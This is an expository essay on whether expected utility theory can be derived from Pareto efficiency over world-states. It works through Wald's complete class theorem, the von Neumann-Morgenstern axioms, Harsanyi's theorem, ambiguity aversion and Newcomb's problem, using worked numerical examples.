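# Deriving expected utility from Pareto efficiency over world-states: independence, continuity and what must still be assumed

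## The argument from Pareto efficiency to expected utility, and the terms it uses

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent that follows it assigns each possible result a number, called its utility, and assigns each way the world might be a probability. It then picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. There are many arguments that a rational agent must choose this way. Coherence arguments try to show that an agent which does not maximise expected utility will sometimes do badly by its own standards, because it will choose one option when another available option would be better in some possible circumstances and no worse in any. Economists call a switch to that other option a Pareto improvement, and an agent is Pareto efficient if it never passes one up. How much of expected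 utility theory follows from Pareto efficiency alone is disputed.

### Dominated and admissible options

Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 4*, gives a small example. An agent has an empty field and cares only about apples; carrots are worth nothing to it. The field is either normal or strange, and the agent cannot tell which by looking. In a normal field, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields ten carrots. In a strange field, planting apples yields five carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. The agent can also do nothing. Counting apples only:

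| | Normal field | Strange field |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Planting apples yields ten more than doing nothing in the normal field and the same in the strange one, so the agent gives up nothing by planting them, whichever field this is.

A *world-state* is a full description of how things might be, apart from what the agent chooses. This example has two, normal and strange. An *outcome* is everything the agent cares about in the result of a choice in a given world-state. Five carrots and bare earth are the same outcome for this agent. If the agent also minded wasted work, they would be different outcomes, and the tie in the strange field would disappear.

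An option is *dominated* when another available option is at least as good in every world-state and better in at least one. It is *admissible* when no available option dominates it. Economists usually make this comparison across people, so a Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off and someone better off. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, points out that the definition has exactly the same form when world-states replace people. In the table, doing nothing is dominated, while planting apples and planting carrots are admissible because each does best in one world-state.

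An agent often learns something before it acts. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible observation. Suppose clover grows on normal fields and never on strange ones. The policy "apples if there is clover, carrots if there is none" then gets ten apples in the normal field and five in the strange one, which dominates every row of the table. Admissibility therefore depends on the *menu*, the set of options available in one decision. Planting apples regardless was admissible before this policy was added to the menu, but is now dominated.

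None of this requires a probability, which is much of the appeal of starting with Pareto efficiency. Carlsmith thinks that Pareto efficiency has an unusually clear claim to be part of rationality. But it is a weak requirement, and it doesn't determine whether to plant apples or carrots. Expected utility theory does, given a probability $p$ that the field is normal and given that each apple is worth one unit of utility. Planting apples then has an expected utility of $10p$ and planting carrots $5(1-p)$, so the agent should plant apples exactly when $p$ is above one third. An argument from Pareto efficiency to expected utility has to get from the weaker requirement to the stronger one, and it has to include a source for the probabilities and utilities.

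### The four axioms and their theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that most discussions of expected utility start from. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as ten apples with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.7. *Mixing* means choosing between options by a chance device with known probabilities: $pX + (1-p)Z$ is the lottery that gives $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms, which Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, states in roughly this form:

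- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent breaks this if it prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor its long-lost wedding album, and still prefers neither when someone adds a dollar to the egg. (Had it been indifferent, the dollar would have tipped the balance.)
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, then it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$. An agent breaks this if it prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, an example from Arbital's *Coherence theorems*.
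- *Independence*: if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, then it prefers $pX + (1-p)Z$ to $pY + (1-p)Z$, for any $Z$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. A parent with one gift and two children breaks this by preferring a fair coin toss to every other way of deciding who gets it.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, then some mixtures of $X$ and $Z$ are better than $Y$ and others are worse. An agent breaks this if it prefers two dollars to one, but would not give up a certain dollar for a chance at two that carried any risk of death, however small.

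The parent's preferences violate independence. If the children are Ann and Ben, the parent prefers a fair toss to giving Ben the gift. Suppose we mix each option, half and half, with giving the gift to Ann. The first becomes a draw that favours Ann three to one, and the second becomes a fair toss. Independence therefore requires the parent to prefer the lopsided draw to the fair toss, but the parent prefers the fair toss.

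By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, giving each outcome a real number, such that for all lotteries $X$ and $Y$

$$X \text{ is at least as preferred as } Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under $X$ and under $Y$. (This version covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which is also the restriction that Gustafsson (2022) adopts in *Money-Pump Arguments*.) The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

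The utilities come from the agent's attitude to risk. If no apples have utility 0 and ten apples have utility 1, the utility of five apples is the probability of winning ten at which the agent is indifferent between five apples for certain and a gamble on ten or none. An agent for whom that probability is 0.7 gives five apples a utility of 0.7. It dislikes gambling with apples but still maximises expected utility. The table treated each apple as worth the same, which assumes that the probability is 0.5.

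If the function exists, independence must hold, because mixing in $Z$ adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and preserves their order. This direction of the theorem is easy to prove, while constructing the function from the axioms is hard. Because the theorem is an "if and only if", violating any single axiom rules the function out.

The theorem is only about preferences between lotteries. It includes no menus or losses and, as Thornley stresses, doesn't refer to dominated choices. Applied to the parent, it implies that no assignment of utilities to "Ann gets the gift" and "Ben gets the gift" fits the parent's preferences. It has no bearing on whether the parent will ever pass up something better.

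Anyone who wants to conclude that failing to maximise expected utility leaves an agent worse off must add a second step. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out the usual argument. By the theorem, an agent that does not maximise expected utility violates an axiom, and an agent that violates an axiom is said to be disposed to make sequences of choices that are sure to leave it worse off than it could have been. The second claim normally rests on money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with less than it started with. In Arbital's example, the pizza eater pays a penny to swap pineapple for onion, swaps onion for mushroom for free, then swaps mushroom for pineapple, and ends up with the original pizza and a penny less. Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence,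 and treats continuity separately. These arguments rely on premises about how agents plan and trade, which one can reject while accepting the theorem.

### Starting from dominance instead

The alternative is to begin with the rule that an agent should never pass up a Pareto improvement, and work out which of the four axioms follow from it. Demski prefers this starting point. A money pump shows what would happen to an agent in a hypothetical series of trades, and Demski sees no purely consequentialist reason to require real decisions to be consistent with hypothetical ones. A Pareto improvement is an option the agent actually has, and pointing it out helps the agent.

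The mathematics goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) studied problems in which a statistician picks a procedure without knowing the true state of affairs. He proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure there is one that is at least as good in every state and is optimal on average under some prior probability over the states. Later results of this type, called complete class theorems, connect admissible policies to priors more closely.

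Demski went further and claimed that independence follows from admissibility if coin flips count as part of the world-state, and that continuity is not needed if utilities may be infinite. This was a brief sketch, with a detailed write-up still in progress. Thornley replied to all such claims that no theorem leads from avoiding dominated strategies to expected utility, since the complete class theorem itself assumes complete and transitive preferences.

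A more recent paper, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026), instead assumes that an agent's choices depend only on the lotteries on offer, and that an agent that had to appoint a successor would appoint one that behaves as it does. It derives from these assumptions a form of expected utility maximisation in which further utility functions break ties left by the first. The proof does not use dominance, so the result does not resolve the question about Pareto efficiency.

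Arbital lists Wald's complete class theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem together as coherence theorems, but they work differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes probabilities and derives utilities. Wald's assumes utilities, which Carlsmith counts among its weaknesses, and derives *weights*. These are non-negative numbers, one per world-state, such that an admissible choice maximises the weighted sum of utilities. If the weights are scaled to add to one, they can be read as a prior probability distribution. Each theorem therefore supplies something the other needs. Demski's plan is to combine them by getting utilities within each world-state from axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, getting the weights from admissibility, and then checking how many of the axioms admissibility makes redundant.

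### What "maximises expected utility" might mean

The phrase covers at least three different conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from arguing for one and announcing another.

The most modest claim is that *one choice looks like expected-utility maximisation*, meaning only that the chosen option comes out best under some set of weights, which need not match the agent's beliefs. Carlsmith imagines an agent that is 99% sure its field is normal. By its own probabilities, planting apples has an expected value of 9.9 and planting carrots 0.05. Yet planting carrots is admissible, because nothing else does as well if the field is strange, and it is the best choice under weights of, say, 0.1 on normal and 0.9 on strange. An agent can therefore be Pareto efficient while ignoring its own probabilities. A commenter on Demski's essay similarly objected that the result lets an observer rationalise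 a choice as maximising but does not show that the agent arrived at it by maximising, and Demski basically agreed.

It takes more to show that all of the agent's choices look like maximisation with the same weights. Suppose the agent can divide its field between the two crops, and always plants half and half. It gets 5 apples if the field is normal and 2.5 if it is strange. This is a best choice only if the weights are a third on normal and two thirds on strange. Under those weights every division of the field is equally good, while under any others it is best to plant a single crop. Suppose the agent also has a second field, of the same unknown kind, with seed that yields 5 apples from planting apples if the field is normal and 10 from planting carrots if it is strange. Half and half now gets 2.5 and 5, which is a best choice only under the opposite weights, two thirds on normal and a third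 on strange. Each choice is admissible on its own menu, but no single pair of weights fits both. An observer who worked out the weights from the first field would have predicted that the agent would plant only carrots in the second. Weights that may change from one decision to the next are therefore of little use for predicting an agent's behaviour.

The claim that *the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms* is of a different kind. It covers every pair of lotteries, including pairs the agent will never meet and options it would never pick. Choices are weak evidence for it, because an agent that takes the egg and leaves the album may prefer the egg, be indifferent, or have no settled preference, and an onlooker sees the same choice in each case. The axioms also do not supply weights. An agent could satisfy all four for lotteries with known chances and still plant half and half whenever it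 did not know what kind of field it had.

A check of the derivation naturally starts with the single undominated choice, because the step from admissibility to weights has a proof there. The next step is to list what that proof assumes about states, outcomes, utilities and chances. Independence follows, with two arguments for it to test, Demski's coin flips and an argument from sequences of choices. The derivation also needs the weights to stay the same from one decision to the next, so that is checked after independence. Continuity and completeness come later because it is doubtful that either follows from dominance, and transitivity is grouped with completeness because the complete class theorem assumes both. Even if every step held, the conclusion would apply only to agents that avoid dominated choices, so the last thing to check is whether anything pushes real agents to avoid them.

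## Getting weights on world-states from a single undominated choice

Suppose an agent chooses once from a menu and picks an option that no other option dominates. By the complete class theorem, there are weights on the world-states under which no other option on the menu has a higher weighted sum of utilities. The proof is short and mostly geometric, and it relies heavily on the assumption that the agent can mix its options.

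### Policies as lists of payoffs

The theorem covers agents that may observe something before they act. There are finitely many world-states $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, finitely many possible observations and finitely many actions. In world-state $\theta$ the agent observes $x$ with probability $p(x\mid\theta)$, and an action $a$ has utility $u(\theta,a)$. A policy $\delta$ assigns an action $\delta(x)$ to each observation, so its expected utility in world-state $\theta$ is

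$$U(\theta,\delta)=\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\,u(\theta,\delta(x)).$$

Statisticians usually work with losses, $L=-u$, and call a policy's expected loss in a given world-state its *risk*, so minimising risk is the same as maximising $U$. The formula takes each world-state separately and averages only over what the agent might observe there. The resulting $n$ numbers, one per world-state, form the policy's payoff vector, which contains everything about the policy that matters for dominance.

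Take the field that is either normal or strange, and make the clover an unreliable sign: it grows on 80% of normal fields and 30% of strange ones. Leaving out "do nothing", there are four policies, with these expected numbers of apples:

| Policy | Normal field | Strange field |
|---|---|---|
| Always plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Always plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Apples if clover, carrots if none | 8 | 3.5 |
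| Carrots if clover, apples if none | 2 | 1.5 |

Following the clover dominates doing the reverse. The other three policies are admissible, at least when the agent must pick one of the four outright.

Now let the agent mix policies as well. The theorem has two halves:

- If a policy maximises $\sum_i w_i\,U(\theta_i,\delta)$ for weights $w_i$ that are all positive, it is admissible.
- If a policy is admissible, it maximises that sum for some weights, none of them negative and not all of them zero.

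The name comes from statistics. A class of policies is *complete* if every policy outside it has a Pareto improvement inside it. A statistician who knows a complete class can therefore search only within it without losing anything. Wald stated the 1947 result in nearly these terms. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treated the finite case.

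### The proof

For the half that starts from positive weights, suppose $\delta$ maximises the weighted sum. If some policy $\delta'$ dominated $\delta$, it would do at least as well in every world-state and better in at least one. Because the weights are all positive, $\delta'$ would then have a larger weighted sum, so $\delta$ could not be the maximiser.

The other half, from admissibility to weights, has four steps.

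1. *The achievable payoff vectors form a convex set.* Let $V$ be the set of payoff vectors that the agent can get, with mixing allowed. If $v$ and $v'$ are in $V$, the agent can follow the policy behind $v$ with probability $\lambda$ and the policy behind $v'$ otherwise. Its expected utility in world-state $\theta_i$ is then $\lambda v_i+(1-\lambda)v'_i$. So $V$ contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, which is what "convex" means. This step assumes both that the agent can mix and that it values a mixture at the average utility of its parts.

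2. *No achievable vector improves on the chosen one.* Let $v^*$ be the payoff vector of the admissible policy. Let $Q$ be the set of all vectors that are at least as high as $v^*$ in every coordinate and higher in at least one, whether or not the agent can achieve them. $Q$ is convex too. Because the policy is admissible, $V$ and $Q$ have no point in common.

3. *A hyperplane separates the two sets.* A hyperplane is a straight line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three, and so on. For any two convex sets with no common point, there is a hyperplane with one set on each side. In symbols, there are numbers $w_1,\dots,w_n$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that $\sum_i w_i v_i\le c$ for every $v$ in $V$ and $\sum_i w_i q_i\ge c$ for every $q$ in $Q$. Since $v^*$ is in $V$, its weighted sum is at most $c$. Since points of $Q$ lie as close to $v^*$ as we like, its weighted sum is also at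 least $c$. So the sum for $v^*$ is exactly $c$, and nothing in $V$ has a higher one.

4. *The weights are not negative.* Raising coordinate $i$ of $v^*$ by any amount $t>0$ gives a point of $Q$. Its weighted sum is $c+t\,w_i$, which must be at least $c$, so $w_i\ge 0$. Dividing every $w_i$ by their total then turns them into a prior.

The vector $(w_1,\dots,w_n)$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, which is why mathematicians call it the normal vector.

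In the clover example, following the clover gives $(8, 3.5)$. With weight $w$ on a normal field, this policy beats always planting apples when $w$ is below $7/11$, and always planting carrots when $w$ is above $3/19$. Any weight from about 0.16 to 0.64 therefore supports following the clover. The range is wide because $(8, 3.5)$ is a corner of the achievable set, and many different lines can touch a corner without cutting into the set.

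The weights also behave like a prior when the agent makes an observation. The weighted sum for a whole policy can be rearranged as

$$\sum_i w_i\,U(\theta_i,\delta)=\sum_x\Big[\sum_i w_i\,p(x\mid\theta_i)\,u(\theta_i,\delta(x))\Big].$$

The action taken after observing $x$ appears only in the bracket for $x$, so the agent can maximise each bracket separately. In that bracket, $w_i\,p(x\mid\theta_i)$ is proportional to the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to $\theta_i$ once the agent has seen $x$. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves in general that choosing the best complete policy in advance is equivalent to updating on the observation and then choosing the best action. With weights of a half each, seeing clover raises the probability of a normal field to $8/11$ and seeing none lowers it to $2/9$. Apples are the better crop when that probability is above a third,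 so the agent should plant apples only if it sees clover.

### A compromise that no prior supports

Demski's example in *Complete Class* isolates the effect of mixing. There are two world-states and no observations, and three of the available actions have payoffs $(2,2)$, $(1,10)$ and $(10,1)$. None of the three dominates another. The $(2,2)$ action is the safest of them, since each of the other two might yield only 1.

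Yet $(2,2)$ is not optimal under any prior. With weight $w$ on the first world-state, it scores 2, while $(1,10)$ scores $10-9w$ and $(10,1)$ scores $1+9w$. The latter two scores add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more. If the agent had to pick a single action outright, $(2,2)$ would be admissible but not optimal under any weights, and the theorem would be false.

Mixing removes the counterexample. Tossing a fair coin between $(1,10)$ and $(10,1)$ gives $(5.5,5.5)$, which is better than $(2,2)$ in both world-states. More generally, choosing $(10,1)$ with probability $\lambda$ and $(1,10)$ otherwise gives $(1+9\lambda,\,10-9\lambda)$, which dominates $(2,2)$ for any $\lambda$ from $1/9$ to $8/9$.

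The half-and-half mixture lies on the line from $(1,10)$ to $(10,1)$, where the two payoffs add to 11. The line's normal vector is $(1,1)$, which scales to a prior of a half on each world-state. This is the only prior that supports the mixture, because if the weights favoured one world-state even slightly, the agent would do better to take the action that pays 10 there. Under equal weights, the mixture and both of its parts have an expected utility of 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility never needs to randomise. The theorem still needs the mixture to be available, because the mixture is what rules out $(2,2)$.

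Choosing an admissible option is different from accepting only Pareto improvements. In the example, $(10,1)$ is admissible, but an agent that has $(2,2)$ and accepts only Pareto improvements will never move to it, because it would lose 1 in the second world-state. Rougier similarly warns statisticians that knowing their rule is inadmissible and another is admissible is no reason to switch to the other. Statisticians sometimes keep a rule they know to be inadmissible because they do not know which rule dominates it.

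### Weights of zero

One half of the theorem requires positive weights, but the other supplies weights that may include zeros. A policy that is optimal under weights that include a zero can still be dominated, so being optimal for some prior is not enough for admissibility. For example, if all the weight is on the first world-state, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both score 1. $(1,0)$ therefore counts as optimal, although $(1,1)$ is better in the second world-state and no worse in the first.

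Rougier states the theorem with strictly positive weights in both directions and argues that any hyperplane touching an admissible point will supply them, but some of these hyperplanes have a zero weight. If the menu is $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, a vertical line touches the admissible point $(1,1)$, and its normal vector is $(1,0)$. A downward-sloping line through the same point has positive weights. The proof therefore has to show that a suitable hyperplane exists, and one always does when everything is finite. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) obtain this as a special case of a more general result about economies in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*.

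A direct argument for the finite case runs as follows. Let $C$ be the set of all directions in which the agent could move away from $v^*$ by changing policy, scaled up or down by any factor: $C=\{t(v-v^*): v\in V,\ t\ge 0\}$. Let $S$ be the set of vectors whose coordinates are all non-negative and add to one. Because $v^*$ is admissible, no direction in $C$ improves some coordinates without worsening any, so $C$ and $S$ do not meet. Both are convex, $S$ is closed and bounded, and $C$ is closed because $V$ has finitely many corners. Some hyperplane therefore separates them with a gap, which means that there are weights $w$ and a number $k$ with

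$$\sum_i w_i c_i<k<\sum_i w_i s_i \quad\text{for all } c \text{ in } C \text{ and } s \text{ in } S.$$

The weighted sum cannot be positive anywhere on $C$, since scaling up a vector with a positive sum would push the sum past $k$. So no move away from $v^*$ raises the weighted sum, and $v^*$ is optimal. Since $C$ contains the zero vector, $k$ is positive, so the weighted sum is positive everywhere on $S$. For every $i$, $S$ contains the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so $w_i>0$.

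For finite problems with mixing, a policy is admissible if and only if it is optimal under some weights that are all positive. With infinitely many actions, the edge of the achievable set can curve, $C$ need not be closed, and some admissible policies are optimal only if some weight is zero, which matters for continuity. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms yield both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone, but *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* proves that, with a countable infinity of world-states, no preferences can satisfy both those axioms and a strict dominance condition.

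### People in place of world-states

The proof does not depend on the coordinates being world-states, so Demski also applies it to people. In this version there are no observations, $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility from a collective decision, and the group can settle decisions by lottery. The same four steps then give each person a weight such that the group's Pareto-efficient decision maximises the weighted sum of everyone's utilities. For example, if two friends would each get a utility of 2 from a mediocre restaurant, 10 from their own favourite and 1 from the other's favourite, they should toss a coin between the favourites, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5.5.

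This is close to a theorem about utilitarianism that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries, and the group's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members'. If the group also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

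The complete class argument assumes only that the group made one efficient choice from a menu, and it gives weights for that menu alone. Harsanyi assumed that the group has complete preferences that satisfy independence, and he obtained one set of weights that applies to all lotteries.

Suppose a parent has one gift, worth 1 to whichever of two children, Ann or Ben, gets it. Giving it to Ann is $(1,0)$, giving it to Ben is $(0,1)$, and tossing a fair coin is $(0.5,0.5)$ in expectation. Equal weights support the toss, but they give all three options the same total, while the parent strictly prefers the toss. That preference violates Harsanyi's assumptions even though the toss is Pareto efficient. Harsanyi's argument takes independence as a premise, so it can't be used to derive independence from Pareto efficiency.

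Neither theorem requires the weights to be equal. Demski compares this with the single agent's case, where the theorem guarantees some prior but not a sensible one. A weight on a world-state can express how likely the agent thinks that state is, because at most one state is actual. The people all exist, so a weight on a person instead expresses how much that person's interests count. Demski calls the shared mathematics an amusing pun and does not infer from it that social utility and expected utility are the same.

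The parallel extends to observations. Suppose the members of a group disagree about what they will observe, so $p(x\mid\theta_i)$ is the probability person $i$ assigns to $x$. The bracketed formula above then multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. Under an efficient policy, influence over later decisions shifts from people who predict badly to people who predict well, a result that *Complete Class* attributes to the researcher Andrew Critch. Demski thinks this may be too harsh on people with mistaken beliefs, who could end up with almost no say.

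### Weights as a description of a choice

The proof constructs the weights after the choice. It starts from $v^*$, however the agent arrived at it, and uses a hyperplane that touches the achievable set there. Jessica Taylor objected on this basis, in the comments on *Complete Class*, that the theorem only rationalises a choice.

Taylor's example was Nash bargaining, a rule under which two parties choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains. On the line from $(1,10)$ to $(10,1)$, the product is largest at $(5.5,5.5)$, so the bargainers choose that point. Equal weights support every point on the line equally well, so someone who knew the weights but not the bargaining rule could not predict the choice. Taylor added that this argument also works as a criticism of Bayesianism. Demski accepted the criticism and wanted to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory would come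 out of the analogy.

Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed a procedure that does generate every efficient outcome. It uses a chance device to choose among several sets of weights, each of which picks out a single corner of the achievable set. This works in the finite case, but someone has to set the chance device's probabilities as well as the weights.

An agent can fit the theorem even if it follows a rule that uses no beliefs about which world-states are likely. Wald's minimax rule, for example, is to choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. Many people regard it as the main rival to expected utility for agents that have no probabilities. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that an agent who follows this rule still chooses as if maximising subjective expected utility, which is expected utility calculated with the agent's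 own probabilities.

A small change to the hyperplane argument shows why. Let $m$ be the highest value that any policy in $V$ can guarantee in every world-state. No vector in $V$ exceeds $m$ in every coordinate, so a hyperplane separates $V$ from the set of vectors that do. Its normal vector gives non-negative weights that sum to one, and under these weights nothing in $V$ scores more than $m$. The minimax policy is worth at least $m$ in every world-state, so its weighted sum is also at least $m$, which makes it optimal under those weights.

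In the clover example, a minimax farmer follows the clover with probability $10/19$ and otherwise plants carrots regardless of the clover. This yields $80/19$, or about 4.2 apples, in either kind of field. The supporting weight on a normal field is $3/19$. This weight comes entirely from the payoffs. The farmer has no opinion about which kind of field it is, so an observer would be wrong to infer from the weight that the farmer thinks the field is probably strange. If apples yielded twice as much in normal fields, the weight would drop to $3/35$, even though the farmer would have learned nothing about the field.

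### Agents that dislike unknown odds

Kuzmics's result matters most for theories of *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The standard evidence for it comes from thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, use a variant with two urns of a hundred balls. One urn contains 49 white balls and 51 black. The other contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. The agent can bet on black from the unknown urn, on white from the unknown urn, or on white from the known urn, and the prize is always the same. These are the chances of winning, in per cent, for three of the 101 possible contents of the unknown urn:

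| Bet | No black balls | 50 black balls | 100 black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, unknown urn | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| White, unknown urn | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| White, known urn | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Unknown urn, coin toss picks the colour | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An agent that bets on the known urn cannot be maximising expected utility, because under any belief about the unknown urn, one of its colours has at least a 50% chance. The known urn has the same role as $(2,2)$ in Demski's example, because no single bet dominates it but a mixture does, as the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961. Letting a coin pick the colour gives a 50% chance whatever the unknown urn contains.

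Kuzmics observed that this holds in general. With finitely many world-states, the choices that the main models of ambiguity aversion can explain but expected utility cannot are exactly those that some mixture of options strictly dominates but no single option does. Once the agent treats a coin toss as one more option on the menu, no such choices remain. *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (Kuzmics 2012), the working paper that became the 2017 article, explains what this means for experimenters. If a subject can randomise and evaluates known chances by expected utility, then any choice that is optimal for that subject would also be optimal for someone who satisfies Savage's axioms.

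Kuzmics's conclusion is about what agents choose, and an ambiguity-averse agent can choose as an expected-utility maximiser does while having different preferences. Offered only the two bets on the unknown urn, an agent that goes by the worst case strictly prefers to toss a coin between them, because tossing guarantees a 50% chance of winning and either bet alone could have no chance. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers to toss, but it is willing to if it thinks the two colours equally likely, so an onlooker can see the same choice from both agents.

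The conclusion also depends on the agent avoiding dominated options, and many people do not. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) ran an experiment very close to Ellsberg's, but one in which the typical Ellsberg choices also conflict with the standard models of ambiguity aversion. Their subjects still made much the same choices. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans and found that 55% preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had the higher chance of winning. The experiment's design suggested that misunderstanding was not the main reason. No weights could make such a choice optimal, so the theorem does not apply to these people.

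Misunderstanding seems to affect choices somewhat. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang found that explaining the problem more clearly moved subjects' choices towards the predictions of the ambiguity-aversion models. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) found that choices that conflict with subjective expected utility often fit no flexible model of complete preferences either. They interpret these choices as a sign that people could not rank the options.

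Greinecker and Kuzmics show that traders in one important setting do not need to randomise, which answers the objection that hardly anyone makes financial decisions by tossing a coin. Consider an asset that will be worth either $-1$ or $1$. A risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit, judges each option by its worst case, and thinks the probability of the high value is between $1/4$ and $3/4$. The asset's expected value is therefore between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. At any known price in that range the trader refuses to trade, because buying and selling each have an expected loss under some belief the trader considers possible. No single belief explains refusing at all these prices, since a risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser would be willing to stay out at only one price. Economists have used this kind of behaviour to explain why many people own no shares.

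Now suppose the trader must commit to a plan before the price is known, by placing a *limit order*, an instruction to buy or sell depending on the price. Suppose also that the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-1$ and $1$ and carries no information about the asset's value. The cautious plan is to buy below $-0.5$, sell above $0.5$ and do nothing in between. Compare it with buying at every price below zero and selling at every price above. The second plan adds a purchase with probability $1/4$, at an average price of $-0.25$, and a sale with probability $1/4$, at an average price of $0.25$. If the asset is worth $x$, the expected gain from these extra trades is

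$$\tfrac14(x+0.25)+\tfrac14(0.25-x)=0.125,$$

whatever $x$ is. A single plan, with no coin toss, therefore dominates the cautious one, and it is the plan that an expected-utility maximiser with a fifty-fifty belief would choose. The unpredictable price has the same effect as the coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that this holds much more generally, including when prices carry information and when the trader dislikes risk. Their theorem doesn't even require the trader's preferences to be complete or transitive.

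The order helps only if the trader keeps to it. Once the price turns out to be, say, $-0.2$, the same worst-case reasoning favours cancelling the purchase. Without a way to commit, an ambiguity-averse trader of this kind may follow a course of action that was dominated from the start. An expected-utility maximiser does not need such commitments.

Greinecker and Kuzmics also address the worry that the weights may be unrelated to the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has a set of beliefs that it takes seriously, and never picks an option when another is better under all of them. Then the weights that support its choice can be chosen from the range spanned by those beliefs. A farmer who is between 95% and 99% sure that the field is normal could not plant only carrots, since planting apples is better throughout that range. But this premise is stronger than Pareto efficiency over world-states.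 It compares options by their expected utility under each belief, so for an agent with one belief, it is the requirement to maximise expected utility.

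## What the theorem takes as given: states, outcomes, utilities and chances

The complete class theorem assumes that someone has already decided which world-states to list, what counts as an outcome, how much each outcome is worth in each state, and which chance devices the agent may use. Without these choices, we can't tell whether an option is dominated. The proof gives weights for the world-states even if the choices were poor.

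### States that the choice cannot affect

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that if she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses these utilities for the case:

| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

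In this table, studying is dominated, but that doesn't make it the worse choice, because studying changes how likely she is to pass. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

To repair the table, we need states that the student cannot affect. The philosopher David Lewis used what he called dependency hypotheses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains as full descriptions of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Three of them matter here:

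| | Passes either way | Passes only if she studies | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Now neither option dominates the other. If the three states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the expected utilities are 0.1 and −0.6, as before.

It is harder to say what the states are in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the past prediction is the state, the table is:

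| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates. Yet if the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get \$900,000 on average and people who take both get \$101,000, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate. They also draw the same problem with different states:

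| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,000 | \$1,001,000 |

In this version, neither choice dominates the other. If utility is proportional to money, taking one box is the best choice under any weight on "right" above 0.5005. In the earlier version, no positive weights make it the best choice. Under the theorem, whether taking one box can be the best choice therefore depends on how someone divides the world into states.

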